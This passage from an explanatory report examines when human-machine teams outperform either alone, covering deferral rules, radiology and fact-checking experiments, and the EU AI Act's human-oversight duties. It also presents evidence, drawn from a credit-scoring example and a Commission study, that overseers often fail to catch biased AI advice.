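If 10 per cent of patients have a condition and the machine puts a particular patient's chance at 30 per cent, that prediction, treated as fresh evidence, counts in favour of the condition, with L at about 3.9. A radiologist who has seen a shadow and put the chance at 60 per cent would then move up to 67 per cent under the formula. But the machine's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the radiologist should probably have gone down. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the prediction as fresh evidence moved radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, seeing the prediction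 made the radiologists less accurate.

### When to send a case to a person

If people combine evidence badly, one answer is to stop asking them to, and have either the person or the machine decide each case. The deferral rule compares the two on the case at hand. Let s be what the machine knows about a case, E the expected cost of errors and C the cost of making the decision. The case should go to the person when

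$$E_{\text{machine}}(s) + C_{\text{machine}} > E_{\text{person}}(s) + C_{\text{person}}$$

Suppose an error costs $500, a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the machine's costs nothing. The radiologist is worth paying only if they lower the chance of an error by more than 10/500, or 2 percentage points.

| X-ray | Machine's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
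| Clear lungs | 1% | 4% | Machine |
| Faint shadow | 20% | 9% | Radiologist |
| Blurred picture | 30% | 29% | Machine |

A simple threshold on the machine's confidence would send a blurred picture to the radiologist, who can do almost nothing with it, when it would be better to retake the picture. The rule for referring cases must be based on the person's error rate for each kind of case, not an overall average.

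A rule for dividing cases between a machine and people requires the machine's stated confidence to match its real error rate. Someone also has to measure how accurately people judge the same kinds of case, including those the machine would normally keep. That requires correct answers, which hospitals often lack because doctors mostly follow up patients whose scans looked suspicious. Whoever sets the rule has to weigh the harm of a missed disease against the harm of a false alarm, and both against the cost of people's time. People may also change once the rule is in force, for instance by working harder, or by tiring sooner, when they get only difficult cases.

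Even with all this information, finding the best rule is computationally infeasible in general, according to a proof cited by Campagner and colleagues, so practical systems rely on approximations. Sending an expert the whole case may also be wasteful. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts to send, using peer review as an example.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the rule to their X-rays for one common finding. Each case could go to the machine alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the machine's prediction. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the machine should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division resulted in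 fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case.

This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and no hospital has tested it. It also treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who still has to look at the X-ray for other reasons saves little time when the machine takes over one finding. The case for dividing the work also depends on the errors radiologists make when they combine the evidence. If they combined it correctly, they should see the machine's prediction in many more cases.

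### Dividing the cases in practice

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested dividing the work between people and AI on an easier task. About 2,000 people judged online whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for better answers. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the arrangements that divided the work, GPT-4o decided the statements for which its confidence was fairly high, and people decided the rest.

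| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the machine's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the estimate | 72.3% |
| Machine alone | 73.3% |
| Divided, people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| Divided, people with the estimate | 74.9% |

Sharing every case produced only augmentation, but dividing the cases between people and the machine produced synergy by a small but statistically clear margin. Showing people the machine's estimate after the division made almost no difference. The researchers also calculated that an ideal combination of the two sets of judgements would achieve 75.3 per cent, so a simple division captured most of the available gain.

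These participants went wrong for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave the machine about the right weight but trusted themselves too much. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they marked as certainly false were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 percentage points to their accuracy, while correcting the weight they gave the machine would have added 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and listen more readily. Two experiments on different tasks are not enough to establish whether this explanation is right.

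The pooled experiments provide encouraging but limited evidence for dividing the work. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain over the better member could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results against both baselines. The researchers treat this as a finding to investigate further, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

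### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Many studies have tried to help people judge a machine's advice by showing its reasons or confidence. The 2024 analysis found that neither made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI provided explanations, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Campagner and colleagues suggest using them to show where the machine is unreliable, or to offer an alternative for the person to consider.

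Confidence displays may not need much detail. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw one of three levels of probability were right 72.5 per cent of the time, about the same as those who saw the exact figure. Those who saw the exact figure spent about 40 per cent less time on statements the machine rated as certainly true than on those it gave even odds.

That can be a sensible way to save effort, but it can go too far. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

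Training has a weak record so far. Before they started, the radiologists read about CheXpert's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test, but they still misused its predictions. Without an untrained group for comparison, the experiment can't rule out that the training helped somewhat. The fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement, and this practice made them faster but had little effect on their accuracy.

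Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, about two ways to improve human-machine teams. One is to teach people to combine several pieces of uncertain evidence, which he calls hard. The other is to train the machine to concentrate on what people overlook. Such a machine might be less accurate alone, but its errors would overlap less with people's, so the team could reach a higher accuracy. The second approach seems more promising because it doesn't require people to do reasoning that even trained professionals find difficult, but the machine would have to be retrained as people's habits change.

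### How long the advantage lasts

A team's advantage can almost disappear as the machine improves. An August 2026 revision of the fact-checking study estimates the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model with internet access. People would still be the better choice for 13.9 per cent of the statements, but only by a little, so even the best division of work would hardly beat the machine alone.

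The arithmetic of overriding shows why. If a person is right 80 per cent of the time, a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, overrides raise the team's accuracy as long as u is less than 44 per cent of c. If the machine improves to 99 per cent, the person alone is right in 0.8 per cent of cases and the machine alone in 19.8 per cent, so u has to be less than about 4 per cent of c. The person is as accurate as before but has to be about eleven times more selective about when to overrule the machine.

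In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament that people could enter with any computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several chess programs on ordinary computers. Their rivals included grandmasters with their own programs and Hydra, a computer built for chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited the way the amateurs directed and compared their programs, which he said made up for their weaker chess. One tournament is weak evidence, but this one became the standard example of a human-machine team beating both people and machines.

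Programs have since become far stronger than any person. Any human contribution should be clearest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use programs. Players choose openings that lead to complicated positions, decide which lines to analyze by computer for many hours, and compare programs whose assessments differ. They can also look for fortresses, positions that a program may rate as winning although the defender can hold out indefinitely.

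Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. Any skill the players add is hard to see, because a strong program may be enough to avoid losing. The federation could measure that skill by entering programs that nobody supervises, with the same computers and time per move. If they drew as often as the supervised programs and lost no more games, the players would be adding nothing that affects the result.

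## What European law asks of the people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that can seriously affect people's lives, such as those that score loan applicants or rank job candidates. An overseer must be able to understand the system, overrule it and stop it. The Act doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch the system's mistakes. When European Commission researchers tested 1,411 professionals, discriminatory advice from an AI changed which applicants the professionals chose, even though the researchers had warned them about it.

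### Who has which duties

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its heaviest requirements on *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, which Annex I covers.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as an example of a high-risk use. An organisation cannot avoid the rules just by having a person make the final decision. The same guidance counts a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about someone's claim for care benefits, because its answers influence what the case handler decides.

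The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the software itself, it is both provider and deployer.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Give the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
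| Build in oversight measures, or specify measures for the deployer | Carry out those measures and follow the instructions |
| State the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| | Monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
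| | Tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out the information that the provider must supply, and its *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 deals with human oversight itself. In the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

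1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements mostly concern the design of the system. A provider can meet them with a clear screen, a good manual and a working override button, even if users rarely notice the system's errors.

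The wording on automation bias is especially weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error, rejecting a machine's correct advice, which was more common in several of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

### Two people for each match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it.

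The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system, according to the explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The second check may add less than it seems to, because both people look at the same picture, and if one misidentifies a blurred face, the other often will too.

The rule also exempts police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These authorities have the most obvious uses for such systems, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption could remove the second check where it is most needed.

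### The new timetable

None of these oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates less than two weeks beforehand.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
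| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the new regulation, the delay is due to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Some guidance already exists. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

Many systems will stay outside the rules even after these dates. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of the same model are also exempt. A bank that buys scoring software in 2027 and never changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

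The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it applies only from the new dates.

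### A loan officer and a credit score

A bank officer, for example, might use a machine's credit score to help decide on consumer loans. A self-employed translator applies and scores just below the bank's cut-off. Her account shows no income in March because a client paid two invoices together in April. The gap lowers her score, but an officer who reads the bank statements can see what happened.

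HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is essential in ambiguous cases like this. The officer needs much more than an override button to exercise that judgement.

| Demand | What the officer needs |
|---|---|
| Understand the system and notice faults | The system's error rates for groups such as the self-employed, and regular totals of whom it refuses |
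| Remain aware of automation bias | Time to read the file before seeing the score |
| Interpret the output | The share of applicants with this score who default, and the main reasons for the score |
| Override it | Permission to approve the loan, without a penalty if a reasonable decision turns out badly |
| Stop it | Someone to call who can suspend the system, and a way to process loans without it |

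The totals matter because an officer sees one file at a time. If a software fault doubled the refusals of self-employed applicants, each refusal could still look reasonable on its own. The provider must report how the system performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate".

Time may be the hardest of these to provide. Suppose the officer has seven working hours and 60 applications a day, which leaves seven minutes for each. If reading a file properly before looking at the score takes 15 minutes, the officer can read only 28 files a day this way. The bank must then hire more officers, choose which files deserve a full reading, or accept that most will get a quick look. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions time, although the "necessary support" that a deployer must provide could include it.

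Formal authority to override a score can also be of little use in practice. If officers have to write a page of reasons to override a score but nothing to accept it, they will accept more scores when they are tired. They may also get the blame when a borrower they approved defaults, while nobody learns that an applicant they refused would have repaid.

That lack of feedback makes it hard for officers to improve. Suppose an officer approves 48 applicants a year whom the machine would have refused, and the machine puts their average risk of default at 15 per cent. About seven will default if the machine is right, and about four if the officer has chosen well and the true risk is 8 per cent. But even if the officer's choices were no better than chance, four or fewer would default about one year in seven. The officer would need several years of results to know whether they had chosen well, and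 some loans take years to go bad. Neither article requires the bank to tell officers how their past decisions turned out.

The bank must monitor the system, but the Act treats this duty as met if the bank follows the existing internal governance rules for financial institutions. Whether anyone checks the officer's overrides may therefore depend on those rules.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

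Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these wrongly assume people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that make this assumption and argues that the evidence shows it is false.

Green's second argument is that if people can't do the job, a rule requiring them to do it makes a bad system look safe. A government agency, or the company that sold it a flawed algorithm, can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts to the overseer, although the agency chose the algorithm and set the overseer's workload. In the Tempe crash, for example, the operator's inattention was the official probable cause, even though Uber had given one person two people's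 work. Green has since pointed out that overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Walter (2023) makes a similar criticism of the draft AI Act and cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Walter recommends relying on human oversight only where it is proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

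Some teams of people and machines do better than either would alone, as the doctors and the machine did in the bowel study, so Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. But nobody can assume that a particular arrangement will work, which is enough to support Green's second argument. An agency that has never tested its overseers has no basis for telling the public that they make the system safe.

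### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, ran one of the largest tests of people in this position. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, set it up in three steps:

1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as applicants. To stand in for job performance, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. To stand in for repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much of it to return to the lender.
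2. They trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair model's advice and 477 had a generic model's advice.

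The professionals with AI saw its grade for each applicant and how each characteristic affected it, and they could reject any recommendation. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These overseers therefore had much of what Article 14 requires, including an explanation of the output, a warning and the power to override it.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias over nationality did not shrink. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians.

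Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so they were far from obeying the AI blindly. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals generally trusted the AI too little, and accepted its advice more readily when it matched their own preferences. This is a different problem from the automation bias addressed in Article 14. The professionals could override biased advice, but some also overrode fair advice that didn't suit their preferences.

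Oversight still seems to have reduced the generic model's discrimination, without preventing it. The professionals rejected so much of the model's advice that their choices were probably less biased than the model's own would have been.

Pay may have been part of the reason. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, fair or generic, so they had a financial incentive to accept discriminatory advice. A loan officer whose bonus depends on few defaults has a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether decisions had been right.

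The experiment was artificial. Participants earned about €4 to €6 on average, while a real bank has lawyers and must protect its reputation. But real bank officers have less time and rarely get an explicit warning that their software may discriminate.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants picked three of five candidates for an interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as their names signalled their race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI recommendations. Each choice was easy to defend on its own, because at least one qualified candidate had to be rejected. An officer who reviews one decision at a time could therefore miss this kind of discrimination.

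The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The warnings and override buttons under Article 14 therefore need to come with checks on the overseers' own decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias and measuring the outcomes of the person and the AI together. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor how the AI system operates but does not explicitly require them to monitor overrides.

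### What a person offers besides accuracy

Some defenders of human oversight reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) also links oversight to fairness in other ways, including empathy and accountability, since a person, unlike a machine, can answer for a decision. On this view, the translator should be able to explain her missing March income to someone who will listen and can change the decision. Being treated as a person matters to her dignity, even if the bank's overall error rate stays the same.

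This is a good argument for giving people an appeal, but a poor one for having an officer glance at every score. An officer who spends seven minutes on a file without speaking to the applicant does little to protect the applicant's dignity. It is also unfair to hold officers responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

Appeals also use the officer's time better. If 5 of the 60 applicants a day appealed and the officer handled only those cases, the officer could spend 84 minutes on each. The applicants would bring facts that the machine never had, and such extra information did help the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. But people appeal only if they suspect something is wrong. A woman who gets a slightly worse score than an otherwise identical man has no way to know, so appeals cannot replace checks for discrimination across many decisions.

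### Showing beforehand that oversight works

Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process had approved it.

Under the AI Act, some deployers must carry out an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's summary. These deployers include banks that use credit scoring, which must describe their oversight measures. Green would also require evidence that the measures work.

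His proposal has drawbacks. Public approval could take a long time, and it suits a government agency better than a private bank. The proposal could also hold the algorithm to a higher standard than the process it replaces. The professionals in the Commission's experiment discriminated without any AI, so an agency that rejects an imperfect system may keep a human process that is just as unfair. The evidence should therefore compare the overseen system with people working alone and with the machine working alone.

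A bank could gather some of this evidence at little expense. It could take 200 old applications for which it knows whether the borrower repaid, give some of them a wrong score and mix them into the officers' normal work, without letting the results affect any real customer. At seven minutes each, this would take about 23 hours of officers' time. Pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender would show whether the officers remove the machine's discrimination or add their own. Old files can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the test would miss some wrongful refusals. But the bank would learn how often its officers notice a wrong score, and regulators could ask for that figure in the impact assessment.
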